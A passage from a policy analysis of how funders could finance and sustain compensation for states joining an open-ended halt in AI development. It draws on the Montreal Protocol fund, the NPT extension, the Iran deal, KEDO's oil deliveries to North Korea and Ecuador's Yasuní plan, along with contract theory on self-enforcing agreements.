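The headline budgets also overstate how much new money donors contribute. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* shows that only 525.6 million of the 965 million dollars was new. Most of the rest was left over from earlier contributions. In November 2026, the parties agreed on 695 million for 2027–2029. According to the Ozone Secretariat, 360 million of this is new and 335 million is carried over, so new contributions fell by almost a third.

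The expert panel had estimated the need at 1.23 to 1.69 billion dollars, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The parties agreed on 41% to 57% of that estimate. Recipients won't necessarily be short by the difference. Delegates had already disputed the panel's figures in July, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States asked for estimates based on countries' actual consumption rather than the maximum the treaty allowed. Australia and the United States said the previous round had far exceeded recipients' needs, and New Zealand objected that overestimates led to large leftover balances. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the money to match the needs the panel had identified.

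The large carryover partly supports the donors' complaint, and the panel conceded that it had been optimistic to assume 19 developing countries would ratify the latest restrictions. Still, the donors decide how much of the estimate to accept, and the less they accept, the less they have to contribute. An AI fund would face the same dispute at every renewal, probably with much less data.

Leftover money helped when a review was delayed. The parties were due to agree on the 2021–2023 budget in 2020, but the pandemic prevented normal negotiations. After four days of online talks, they decided to use unspent funds as an interim budget, according to SAICM Knowledge. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/1* set this at 268 million dollars, with priority for 2021. The parties did not adopt the full budget of 540 million dollars, 475 million of it new, until July 16, 2022, more than halfway through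 the three-year period, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022).

Some of the old money still wasn't needed, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.V/1* held back 246 million dollars for use after 2023. A fund that spent everything it received each term would have had nothing to pay out during an 18-month delay. The illustrative AI fund would need about 15 billion dollars in reserve to cover such a delay.

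The precedent is a weaker guide to how long compensation would last. Countries phase out the chemicals on a known timetable, so the panel can forecast needs well beyond the current budget. It expects them to fall from 1.1 to 1.3 billion dollars in 2030–2032 to 600 to 700 million in 2033–2035, according to allAfrica. Nobody could give donors a similar forecast for a conditional halt.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25 years

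The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in March 1970. Most members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to pursue disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed an unlimited treaty, but some states without nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, didn't want to bind themselves forever to a bargain whose effects they couldn't foresee. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* uses the treaty as its main case, arguing that the treaty's members faced the kind of uncertainty in the model and chose the solution the model predicts.

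Article X required the parties to hold a conference after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The article didn't list letting the treaty lapse as an option, though a short final extension would have had much the same effect. It therefore guaranteed a review but made continuation more likely.

In 1995, a conference of the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In exchange, states without nuclear weapons obtained a stronger process of five-yearly reviews, disarmament principles that included completing a nuclear test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Once the treaty was permanent, those states could no longer use its expiry to press for the promises to be kept. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022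 all ended without an agreed final document, in 2015 because of the dispute over the Middle East.

The members gave up their deadline at once, but the promises they received depended on years of further action by others. A state receiving compensation for an AI halt would be in a similar position if it agreed at a review to remove the halt's sunset clause while its payments still needed renewal every five years.

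### The Iran deal's dated limits

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Many of the limits had end dates. For ten years Iran would run no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium) at its Natanz plant. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Inspectors would monitor its uranium mines and mills for 25 years. Its promise not to seek nuclear weapons had no end date.

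The sanctions relief, which served as Iran's compensation, had no end date and was meant to outlast most of the limits on its nuclear program. Under one provision, the European Union and the United States would take further steps to end sanctions after eight years, or earlier if international inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. A compensation fund could likewise end payments on a set date or when an agreed body declared the end criteria met, whichever came first. The independence of that body would matter a great deal.

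Critics objected mainly to the expiry dates. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the US Congress in March 2015, during the nuclear talks, that Iran could wait for the restrictions to expire and then build up its program legally. Supporters replied that ten or fifteen years of limits were better than none, that monitoring would continue afterwards, and that later governments could negotiate again. The two sides disagreed mostly about whether Iran would have changed by the time the limits expired, which no date in the text could settle.

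President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, when most of its limits still had years to run. The sunset provisions were among his objections, and he called them unacceptable. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%. The expiry dates contributed to this early failure by giving the deal's opponents a reason to leave.

An approaching expiry date forced a decision under the Iran nuclear deal, which let its members restore United Nations sanctions if Iran broke its commitments. That power was due to lapse on October 18, 2025. Britain, France and Germany started the process on August 28, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Iran, Russia and China disputed that the move was legal. Funders and recipients of an AI halt would face the same pressure near the end of each term, when whichever side stood to lose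 most from expiry would have to use its leverage before the term ended.

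## How funders could finance an open-ended promise and keep it

The government that signs a compensation agreement may leave office long before the halt ends, and legislatures that had no part in the deal would then have to provide most of the money. A funder can ask each legislature for the next payment, set money aside at the start, or pay investors or insurers to bear the risk of a long halt. Setting money aside protects recipients best, but securing the illustrative 10 billion dollars a year could tie up hundreds of billions. Investors and insurers probably wouldn't take much of the risk at a price worth paying.

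### What one legislature can promise for the next

The US Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only if Congress has appropriated it, and Congress votes on most foreign aid one year at a time. A president could promise to pay for as long as a halt lasted, but officials who spend more than Congress has appropriated violate the Antideficiency Act. E&E News' *DOE spent money not appropriated by Congress* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, said the Department of Energy should report a violation if its 2025 spending had exceeded its appropriations.

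Congress could instead pass a permanent appropriation, as it has for interest on the national debt. Opponents would then have to win a vote to stop the payments, rather than just block the yearly funding. A later Congress could still repeal the law. If the promise were a treaty, breaking it would violate international law, but American courts apply a newer statute over an older treaty when the two conflict, so recipients couldn't count on those courts to get them the money.

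Germany's constitution might rule out an uncapped promise. In 2012 its Federal Constitutional Court let Germany join the euro area's rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, only if the country's liability could not rise above about 190 billion euros without German consent. The court has also held that parliament must not accept permanent treaty arrangements that make Germany liable for other states' decisions at a cost nobody can foresee. A promise of compensation for a pause that only the United States and China could end would come close to such an arrangement.

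### How public accounts would treat the promise

Accountants call a debt that depends on an uncertain event a contingent liability. Under IPSAS 19, the international public-sector standard on the subject, a government puts a liability on its balance sheet if a past event has created an obligation, payment is more likely than not, and it can estimate the amount reliably. If an obligation fails any of these tests, the government only describes it in the notes to its accounts, and can omit it if payment is a remote possibility.

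A funder could account for a promise to compensate states during a halt in two ways, depending on what creates the obligation. If signing the agreement creates it, the funder should record the expected cost of the whole promise, about 72 billion dollars in the running example. If each year of compliance creates a new obligation, the funder records at most the 10 billion dollars for the current year and mentions the rest in a note.

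For a single obligation, IPSAS 19 lets a government start its estimate from the most likely outcome, though it must adjust the figure if the other outcomes are mostly higher. A treasury that thought the fast case slightly more likely could start from 19 billion dollars, and its auditors would have to argue for a higher figure.

The statistical manual of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also keeps most contingent liabilities off the balance sheet and lists them separately. IMF and World Bank guidance on government guarantees recommends estimating the cost before signing, limiting the total and budgeting for expected losses in advance. The United States has budgeted for its loan guarantees in roughly this way since 1992, by charging the present value of their expected cost to the year it makes them. If it treated compensation for a halt the same way, Congress would have to budget 72 billion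 dollars in the first year. That would be honest accounting, but it would give the government a strong reason to promise only one year at a time.

### The fuel oil promised to North Korea

Yearly appropriations require no money up front, and the United States has already used them to pay for a freeze with no fixed end. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to shut down a small reactor and a plutonium plant and to stop building two larger reactors. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), the unfinished reactors could have produced enough plutonium for about 50 bombs a year. In exchange, an international consortium would build two light-water reactors (LWRs), a type less suited to making weapons, with a target date of 2003. The United States would also arrange 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year "pending completion of the first LWR unit" (*Agreed Framework*,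 PA-X Peace Agreements Database).

The 500,000 tons of oil promised each year were meant to replace the energy North Korea gave up, but the amount was a rough estimate. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), it was what one power station could burn in a year at full capacity, though the station actually ran at about 40%. The promise fixed the tonnage but not the price, which fell from over $136 a ton, including shipping, in October 1996 to less than $86 in February 1999. The funders therefore didn't know what a year would cost or how many years they would have to pay for.

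The promise was also not legally enforceable. The State Department wanted the freedom to respond to North Korea's behaviour, so it chose a nonbinding political agreement, which did not need Congress's approval. GAO warned that such agreements can pressure Congress to pay for commitments it had little part in making.

In 1995 the United States, Japan and South Korea set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to carry out the deal. South Korea and Japan were to pay for most of the reactors, at an estimated 4 billion dollars or more, while the United States took the lead in supplying oil. The State Department expected to contribute 20 to 30 million dollars a year to KEDO, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1997). But the first full year's oil cost 67 million dollars, and the forecast depended on other countries paying the difference.

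Most of them gave little or nothing. Rust Deming, a State Department official, told senators in Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998) that the United States had approached 37 countries and that the original estimate had been "overly optimistic". Congress had offered an extra 10 million dollars if other countries matched it, but almost all of their money had arrived before the offer and so didn't count. The American share of oil contributions rose from about half to nearly all, as figures from the Congressional Research Service show:

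| Year | Contributed for oil by all countries (millions of dollars) | Contributed by the United States (millions of dollars) | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 12.2 | 5.5 | 45% |
| 1996 | 41.6 | 22.0 | 53% |
| 1997 | 40.1 | 21.0 | 52% |
| 1998 | 64.9 | 46.4 | 71% |
| 1999 | 77.6 | 61.6 | 79% |
| 2000 | 76.1 | 60.6 | 80% |
| 2001 | 89.9 | 70.3 | 78% |
| 2002 | 92.4 | 90.5 | 98% |

KEDO borrowed to cover its early funding gaps. In May 1997 it owed about $46 million to banks and oil suppliers, according to GAO, and it had bought less than a fifth of the oil due by October. Its only reserve was a $19 million fund from Japan, enough for about three and a half months of oil at 1996 prices. KEDO used the fund as security for loans, so the money was already committed when the next shortfall came.

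KEDO delivered the full 500,000 tons of oil on time in only one of its first three full delivery years, 1996. GAO found that deliveries for 1997 ran into January 1998 and those for 1998 into February 1999. No oil arrived in some months, but more than 100,000 tons arrived in October 1996, and North Korea's ports struggled to unload it. The ships' waiting time cost KEDO about $3 million. North Korea asked for a schedule covering future years, but the first one, received in February 1999, covered only that year and came with a warning that the timing depended on approval by the donors' legislatures.

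### Yearly fights in Congress

By July 1998 KEDO had delivered 152,000 tons of the oil due that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had threatened "unpredictably serious" consequences, and the country had started maintenance work at its plutonium plant. Deming told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the work took place under international supervision and did not break the agreement. Senators from both parties wanted the deal to survive, but Craig Thomas, who chaired the hearing, complained that KEDO was still in debt even though Congress had granted the administration's full request for oil money.

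That autumn Congress threatened to withhold the next year's money, then granted the full 35 million dollars with conditions that the president could waive on national security grounds. Arms Control Today's *Congress Okays KEDO Funding; Japan Lifts LWR Funding Block* reports that President Clinton had already moved 15 million dollars from other foreign aid to buy oil. At the end of October KEDO still had no certain funding for 130,000 tons of oil that Washington had promised to deliver by the end of the year. Manyin's *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (2005) reports that from 1998 until American funding stopped, each yearly foreign aid act required the president to certify progress in nuclear and missile talks before KEDO got any money. Opponents of the deal could therefore try every year to add conditions or stop the money.

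Even in 2002, the American contribution was only about one dollar in every 22,000 of federal spending. An AI compensation fund would need far more money, but if the main parties in Congress backed the halt, that money might be easier to secure than aid to North Korea, which had little support there.

Meanwhile the end date kept getting later. Workers broke ground for the reactors in August 2001 and poured the first concrete a year later. By then the first reactor was unlikely to run before 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. It attributes the delays mainly to political tension, especially after North Korea's 1998 missile test. In 1997 GAO had estimated that the oil would cost a total of 407 to 470 million dollars if the first reactor was ready in 2001 or 2002. Donors had contributed 495 million by the end of 2002, and at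 that year's rate another five years of oil would have cost about 460 million more, almost doubling the bill.

A completed reactor would have ended the oil payments, and the consortium could influence how fast it was built. But South Korea and Japan were paying for the reactors, while the United States paid for most of the oil, so the country that would have saved the most from an early finish wasn't financing the construction. An AI fund could avoid this by having the same states pay for both compensation and safety research, although money speeds up research less reliably than construction.

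### Why the oil stopped

The shipments ended because of a dispute over uranium enrichment, not their cost. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret program to enrich uranium, which offered another route to a bomb. On November 14 KEDO's board, made up of the United States, South Korea, Japan and the European Union, suspended oil deliveries starting in December. In its statement, which did not mention money, KEDO (2002) condemned the program and made future shipments depend on North Korea dismantling it.

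President Bush decided on the suspension the night before the board met, according to CBS News. The other members agreed only after a long debate, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Allies Agree With U.S., Suspend Oil for N. Korea* (2002), and they let a tanker already on its way deliver its 47,000 tons. Some American officials had wanted to leave the deal anyway. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, later wrote that the intelligence on enrichment was "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework." In December North Korea announced it would restart its frozen facilities, and in January 2003 it said it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

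Contributions peaked in 2002, so the donors had not run out of money. But the open-ended cost caused the debts and late deliveries of the 1990s, which made Washington a less credible partner. It may also have made the deal easier to end, because when one country pays 98% of the cost, the other donors can't keep the payments going without it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had asked Congress for only $50 million for oil in 2003, so deliveries might have fallen short again even without the dispute. We can only guess whether late oil gave North Korea a reason to enrich uranium.

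The Congressional Research Service's *Assistance to North Korea* (2009) describes how donors resumed oil shipments in 2007, when North Korea again agreed to freeze its plutonium facilities and began disabling them. This time they promised aid worth up to a million tons of oil, tied to specific steps, rather than a yearly supply with no end date. That capped the cost, but the talks still collapsed in 2009.

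### Setting money aside

KEDO had early problems because it promised the oil first and then had to ask for money each year. In a prefunded trust, funders instead pay in at the start. Trustees pay the recipients each year and return whatever remains to the funders when the halt ends. The table shows how long different sums would last if the trust paid 10 billion dollars a year and earned 3%, using the same invented odds as before.

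| Set aside at the start (illustrative) | How long it lasts | Chance the halt outlasts it |
|---|---|---|
| 46 billion dollars | 5 years | 43% |
| 72 billion | 8 years | 34% |
| 100 billion | 12 years | 28% |
| 250 billion | 46 years | 5% |
| 333 billion | For ever | None |

The funders would probably get back most of the 250 billion dollars they set aside. Besides the compensation itself, they would pay the difference between the interest on the money they borrow and what the trust earns on it. If that gap is half a percentage point, it comes to 1.25 billion dollars in the first year. They could also give the trust their own government bonds and raise no cash at the start. A legislature that later wanted to stop paying would then have to default on its bonds, which would damage its credit. But finance ministries would resist this option because the bonds would count as public debt from the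 first day.

Low investment returns could still empty the trust early. At a 2% return, the 250 billion dollars would last 35 years and have a 9% chance of running out during the halt, and 333 billion would no longer last forever. A later government might also be tempted to take back such a large, visible sum, so the trust would need to be outside any one funder's control. It would also need rules on when trustees could withhold payment. Without them, a trust funding North Korea's oil would have kept paying after the enrichment program came to light, or left its trustees to decide without a mandate whether to stop.

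A reserve with a preset cap costs less because the promise ends when the money runs out. With a cap of 100 billion dollars, funders would know their maximum cost, and recipients would bear an expected loss of about 24 billion dollars from halts that outlast the reserve. Canada's second fishery program worked this way and ran out of money early. KEDO had the worst of both arrangements because it backed an unlimited promise with a limited reserve.

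A rolling reserve seems a better compromise. The funders would put in $46 billion, enough for five years, and then add about $8.6 billion a year so that the reserve always held five years of payments. If a legislature refused one year's contribution, recipients would still have about four years of money and time to find another funder. A reserve like this would have prevented most of KEDO's late deliveries, but the oil payments would still have ended in 2002 because the donors had decided to stop them.

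### Callable capital

Development banks can make large promises without collecting all the money. Their member states pay in a small part of the capital they have pledged, and the rest is callable, meaning the bank can demand it only if it can't pay its own debts. Members of the World Bank's main lending arm have paid in less than a tenth of their capital, and the bank has never had to call the rest. Members of the European Stability Mechanism have paid in about 80 billion euros of its roughly 700 billion in capital.

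An illustrative AI fund could hold 72 billion dollars in cash and have the right to call another 261 billion from its member states, which together would cover a halt of any length at 3% interest. The states' treasuries would like keeping most of the money until the fund needed it. Development banks can leave such capital uncalled because borrowers repay their loans, but recipients of compensation don't repay anything. The fund would therefore have a 34% chance of calling on its members, and the calls would have an expected present value of about 33 billion dollars.

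Once its cash ran out after eight years, the fund would also have to call 10 billion dollars from its members every year until the halt ended, which would return them to something like yearly appropriations. A treaty could oblige them to pay automatically, as the one for the euro area's fund does, but some legislatures would have to vote again. The US Congress, for example, has not appropriated most of the callable capital it has authorized for the World Bank.

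### Selling the risk

A fund could try to pay investors to take the risk of a long halt, perhaps by buying a bond that paid 10 billion dollars a year until the halt ended. The fund's income would then last as long as its obligation. In November 2004 the European Investment Bank (EIB) and the French bank BNP Paribas offered something similar to British pension funds, whose costs rise when pensioners live longer than expected. The EIB's 25-year bond was to raise 540 million pounds. Its yearly payment would start at 50 million pounds and fall with the number of survivors among men in England and Wales who had been 65 in 2003, so it would pay more if they lived longer.

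Too few pension funds wanted the bond, so the banks withdrew it without issuing any. Buyers would have had to pay the full price up front to protect themselves against a fairly small part of their risk. The bond tracked men of a single age, but the pension funds also paid women and people of other ages. It also ended after 25 years, just when unexpectedly long lives would cost the most. A bond tied to an AI halt could match the fund's obligation exactly, but it would be far harder to price because actuaries have long records of deaths and none of AI halts.

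Alternatively, investors could lend the fund 100 billion dollars for ten years and lose it all if the halt was still running at the end. In the example, the chance of that is 31%. A safe loan at 3% interest would grow to 135 billion dollars over the same period. To match that return on average, these investors would need about 195 billion whenever they were repaid, so the fund would pay 60 billion more than on a safe loan if the halt ended in time. They would also want a further margin for taking the risk. The worldwide market for catastrophe bonds, which work this way for hurricanes and earthquakes, was only around 50 billion dollars at the end of 2024.

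Insurance companies would face the same problem. A company that insures 10,000 houses against fire can predict its yearly claims well, because most of the houses won't burn and one fire rarely makes another more likely. An AI halt is a single event. A hundred insurers could each take 1% of the liability, but if the halt was long, they would all have to pay at the same time.

Governments can still spread the cost among many taxpayers so that each pays little. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind showed in 1970 that this can make a public project's risk almost negligible, provided the project's results are unrelated to people's other income. That condition would probably fail here, because a long halt would also hold back growth and tax revenue in the states paying the compensation. Suppose a dollar is worth 50% more to taxpayers in the slow case because they are poorer than they would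 have been. The illustrative promise then costs them the equivalent of $103 billion instead of $72 billion.

The size of this effect is very uncertain. Existing AI systems would keep working during a halt, so revenues might still grow, but more slowly. Governments that had borrowed expecting rapid AI growth would have the most trouble paying. The safest funders would be rich states whose budgets depended little on AI progress, but the United States, which would probably have to pay a large share, isn't one of them.

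## Whether recipients would stay in

A recipient can take its payments for several years and then resume training, and it will be tempted to whenever leaving looks better than staying. A payment that was enough when it signed may be far too small ten years later. But a recipient that has scrapped its equipment may no longer be able to threaten to leave, which would let the funders pay it less.

### The recipient's condition

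A recipient has a reason to stay only as long as

*P* + *S* ≥ *L*

Here *P* is the expected present value of the compensation a recipient would still receive, and *S* is the value of the safety it would lose by leaving. *L* is what it would gain by leaving, mainly from avoiding further losses, minus sanctions and the cost of restarting. The condition has to hold on every date until the halt ends.

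*S* includes only the safety that would disappear if that particular state left, so it is small for most states. If the United States or China left, the halt would probably collapse and all of its protection would be lost. A small state could leave and still be protected by everyone else's restraint, so compensation and sanctions would have to provide nearly all of its reason to stay. It might also gain little by leaving if the remaining members controlled the supply of chips. A state of any size will put *S* close to zero if its government thinks the danger is exaggerated.

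Over time, changes on either side of the condition can make it fail. The table uses the illustrative $10 billion a year, the same invented odds and a 3% discount rate. It assumes that a state that left would avoid its whole loss while the others kept to the halt.

| Illustrative case (billions of dollars) | Years elapsed | Loss per year | Payment per year | Uncovered per year | Expected present value of all future uncovered losses |
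|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses grow by 5% a year, payments stay level | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 105 |
| | 5 | 12.8 | 10 | 2.8 | 275 |
| | 10 | 16.5 | 10 | 6.5 | 420 |
| Losses stay level, payments fall by 20% a year | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 47 |
| | 5 | 10 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 103 |
| | 10 | 10 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 119 |

The state will stay in only if the safety it gains and the penalties it avoids are together worth at least the amount in the last column. If losses grow, that amount quadruples in ten years because both the losses and the halt's expected remaining length increase.

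The recipient's decision depends on everything it expects from then on, so it might stay through a bad year if it trusted the funders to make up the shortfall. It might also leave while payments were still arriving in full, for example if an election in the main funding state made future payments doubtful. A rival power is also tempted to leave by the chance to overtake the other side. Gan's estimate that two rivals could support cooperation for about 19 months is based on that temptation and doesn't include lost income.

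### When a recipient can no longer leave

Economists call it hold-up when one party makes a sacrifice it can't undo and the other then demands better terms. A state that dismantles its data centers or chip plants for a halt is exposed to this. A state that dismantles nothing is exposed too, because stored chips become obsolete and engineers find other work.

Suppose the illustrative halt has lasted five years and the state is still losing 10 billion dollars a year, so its expected future losses are 115 billion. Suppose also that it gives no weight to safety. If it could restart at no cost, the funders would have to keep paying the full 10 billion a year to keep it in the halt. If getting back to the frontier would cost 50 billion in new plant, leaving would be worth only 65 billion to the state, and the funders could cut the payment to about 5.6 billion a year without losing it. With a restart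 cost of 115 billion, they could stop paying altogether. Concern for safety weakens the recipient's position further, since a state that values the halt highly will accept a lower payment.

Funders might avoid pressing one recipient to accept worse terms for fear of alarming the others. But a state that expects such pressure later has good reasons to ask for more money at the start, refuse to dismantle anything or hide some of its capacity. All three make a halt harder to agree on or verify. The MIRI draft's withdrawal terms would make recipients more vulnerable to this pressure, because a state that left couldn't keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence.

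### Moving the reward later

Most of the theory of agreements that no court can enforce comes from labour economics. In *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (1988), Thomas and Worrall studied a firm and a worker who can each walk away without penalty and trade labour at a market wage that varies randomly. They call a contract self-enforcing if neither side ever has an incentive to break it. The worker dislikes risk and the firm doesn't mind it, so the best contract keeps the wage as steady as it can. Each market wage has a range of contract wages around it. The contract wage changes only when it is outside the range for the current market wage, and then by just enough to bring it back in.

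*Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, a survey by Thomas and Worrall (2007), shows that under the best contract the wage rises only when the worker would otherwise leave and falls only when the firm would. A compensation fund that followed this rule would keep payments level until a recipient was about to leave, then raise them just enough to keep the recipient in. It would cut payments only if the funders were about to leave. Automatic cuts would break the rule unless the recipient's losses were also falling.

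*The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) models a principal, who must honour the current period's terms but can refuse to continue in the next, and an agent, who can break the agreement at any time. Ray shows that every efficient agreement of this kind eventually reaches the best terms for the agent that the principal would still accept. If the agent doesn't start with those terms, the rewards come late, because money promised for year ten discourages the agent from leaving in every year before it, while money paid in year one has no effect after that. Ray cites similar work on foreign investment, where the gains move over time towards the government that could seize the investor's assets.

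In the running example, each of these three schedules is worth the same 72 billion dollars on the first day, and losses stay level at 10 billion dollars a year.

| Years elapsed | Expected losses still to come | Falling by 20% a year, from 29 billion | Level at 10 billion | Rising by 5% a year, from 4.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| 5 | 115 | 36 | 115 | 158 |
| 10 | 124 | 14 | 124 | 221 |

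The last four columns give expected present values in billions of dollars. Under the falling schedule, a recipient that has been paid generously for five years can expect only $36 billion more in payments, against $115 billion in future losses. Under the rising schedule, its expected remaining payments always at least equal its expected remaining losses, even though the yearly payment is below the yearly loss for the first 18 years.

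The rising schedule requires far more trust in the funders. After ten years the recipient would have lost 100 billion dollars and received about 53 billion, and it would be relying on the funders to keep increasing the payments. By then it might be unable to restart AI development, which is when the funders would be most tempted to cut the payments. A declining schedule protects recipients better if a funder stops paying, but it gives them less and less reason to stay in the pause.

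Ray considers whether the principal would honour such a promise or replace the agent with a new one on the original, cheaper terms. The rewards can come late if other agents would see what happened or if a replacement is costly to find, but not if replacement is free. An AI fund couldn't replace China with another country, but it could stop paying. The late rewards also disappear if the two sides bargain again every period with the same relative strength. A five-yearly review that renegotiated the size of the payment could remove the increases from a rising schedule in this way, so the review would have to have no power over them.

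Better-timed payments also can't sustain an agreement if the parties gain too little from it. According to MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), two parties can sustain a self-enforcing contract only if their joint gain from continuing it, rather than ending it, is large enough. If losses compound while the value of safety stays the same, then after some year no payment schedule can keep both the funders and the recipient in the agreement.

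Like the simpler unemployment models, the wage models leave out saving and borrowing, so they understate how easily a rich state could get through the early years of a rising schedule, when payments are low.

### Escrow and exit deposits

An escrow account held by a third party would let the reward come late without requiring recipients to trust the funders. Suppose the illustrative fund pays 8 billion dollars a year in cash and puts the other 2 billion into an account in the recipient's name. The recipient gets the balance when the halt ends but forfeits it by leaving early. The funders can't take the money back while the recipient complies. At 3% interest, the balance would be about 11 billion dollars after five years and 23 billion after ten.

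Akerlof and Katz (1988), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, call the equivalent in employment a worker's trust fund. An account like this starts empty, so it gives a state no reason to stay in during the first months. It also grows too slowly to offset compounding losses. In the example with 5% growth, the account would hold 23 billion dollars against 420 billion of uncovered losses.

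A deposit paid on joining and forfeited on exit would give recipients a reason to stay from the first day. *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?* (1986) discusses a similar arrangement, in which a worker pays a bond on taking a job. Poor states could hardly afford a deposit, though the fund could put part of their first years' compensation toward it. A deposit of 20 billion dollars might keep a recipient in through a budget crisis or one hostile government, but it wouldn't keep in a state whose losses had permanently outgrown its compensation. Recipients would also need to be confident that the funders couldn't invent a violation to keep the money.

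### Mothballing and minimum payments

Hold-up is less of a danger if a state can store its equipment under seal instead of destroying it. If restarting costs 10 billion dollars instead of 50 billion, the funders in the earlier example could cut the payment only to 9.1 billion a year, not to 5.6 billion. But keeping the equipment makes breakout quicker as well as making the threat to restart believable. North Korea had only frozen its plutonium facilities, so it could announce their restart within weeks of the decision to stop the oil shipments.

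Mothballing chips protects a recipient for only a few years, because stored chips still go out of date. Skilled staff would lose their skills if they stopped working, but paying them to do safety research would keep most of those skills current.

A minimum payment period, in effect a long notice period, helps with what mothballing can't preserve. If a state would need four years to rebuild, the funders could guarantee four years of payments from the day they decide to stop. In year five of the illustrative halt, that guarantee would be worth about 33 billion dollars, compared with 115 billion for payments until the halt ends. The money would have to be held in a reserve, because a funder willing to break the main promise may break this one too.

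A sensible scheme would give a state more financial protection as it became less able to restart. If inspectors require a state to destroy a plant, the fund should pay for the plant at that point, while the state can still refuse. Yearly payments and a shorter guarantee could cover equipment under seal. This would bring forward only the part of the cost that is easiest to value.

### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil alone

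In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, asked other countries to pay Ecuador to leave the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT) oil fields untapped indefinitely. The fields lie under Yasuní National Park, an exceptionally biodiverse part of the Amazon where some Indigenous groups avoid contact with outsiders. The offer covered 846 million barrels, about a fifth of Ecuador's reserves, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Ecuador asked for at least 3.6 billion dollars, half of the revenue the state would lose.

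The United Nations Development Programme set up a trust fund with Ecuador's government in August 2010. *Sell the oil deposits!* (Bucaram, Fernandez and Grijalva, 2016) reports that anyone who gave at least 50,000 dollars would receive a Yasuní Guarantee Certificate with a face value equal to the contribution. The certificate paid no interest and had no expiry date as long as Ecuador kept its promise not to drill. If Ecuador drilled, it would have to refund the face value. Smaller contributions counted as donations and earned no certificate.

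The certificates worked like a weak exit penalty. Bucaram and colleagues' middle estimate of the oil's value to the state is 10.5 billion dollars. Even if Ecuador had collected the whole 3.6 billion, it could have refunded every contributor, drilled, and been 6.9 billion dollars better off than if it had kept the money and not drilled, before counting any value it placed on the intact park. At a 3% discount rate, a contribution refunded after ten years would have lost about a quarter of its value.

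A brochure from the Government of Ecuador gave a first target of 100 million dollars by the end of 2011. By 2013 donors had pledged 336 million and delivered 13.3 million, or 0.37% of the full amount sought, according to Bucaram and colleagues. But the campaign group Amazon Watch says the 336 million included cancelled debt and gifts in kind, and the UN programme told the news site RTCC that the fund it helped run had commitments of 52 million and deposits of 10 million.

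Correa cancelled the plan in August 2013 and blamed the lack of foreign support, as Watts (2013) reported in the Guardian. Only certificate holders could ask for their money back, according to Ecuador Times' *The Government will reimburse Yasuni taxpayers exceeding $ 50,000* (2013).

The state then invested about 2 billion dollars in the fields, which began producing in 2016. In August 2023 almost 59% of voters chose to close them, this time without any foreign compensation. By then the fields produced about 55,000 barrels a day, 11% of national output, and earned the state around 1.2 billion dollars a year, according to ABC Color's *Tribunal electoral de Ecuador rechaza demanda contra Yasunidos por referéndum petrolero* (2026). The cash that donors had contributed by 2013 equals about four days of that income.

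The Constitutional Court had allowed one year for the closure, but the government said that was unsafe and adopted a five-year plan. *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero* (Morales, 2024) reported that the government closed the first of 247 wells in August 2024, a year after the vote. In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights also ordered Ecuador to stop production immediately. Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador* (2026) found that production continued throughout 2025, and oil was still flowing in September 2026, according to Amazon Watch's *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026). A state that has left a halt and built an industry can be much harder to bring back than it would have been to keep in.

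### Why the money never came

Bucaram and colleagues argue that the price was too low from the beginning. The plan's designers assumed that Ecuador would receive 32 dollars a barrel, although the American benchmark price in 2007 was around 72. Using later official assumptions, they value the state's share of the oil at between 6.9 and 16.1 billion dollars, depending on the oil price and the discount rate. The value fell below 3.6 billion in only 0.044% of a million simulations. They conclude that Ecuador never had enough incentive to keep its promise.

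This is the recipient's condition with *S* left out. Ecuador had said it would bear half the loss, which suggests it valued the park at about 3.6 billion dollars or more when it thought the oil was worth 7.2 billion. If its valuation stayed at 3.6 billion and the oil was really worth 10.5 billion, Ecuador would have been 3.3 billion short even if donors had paid in full, which would have put the plan under strain. But the oil price can't be the main reason the plan ended when it did, because 13 million dollars would have been far too little at any of these prices.

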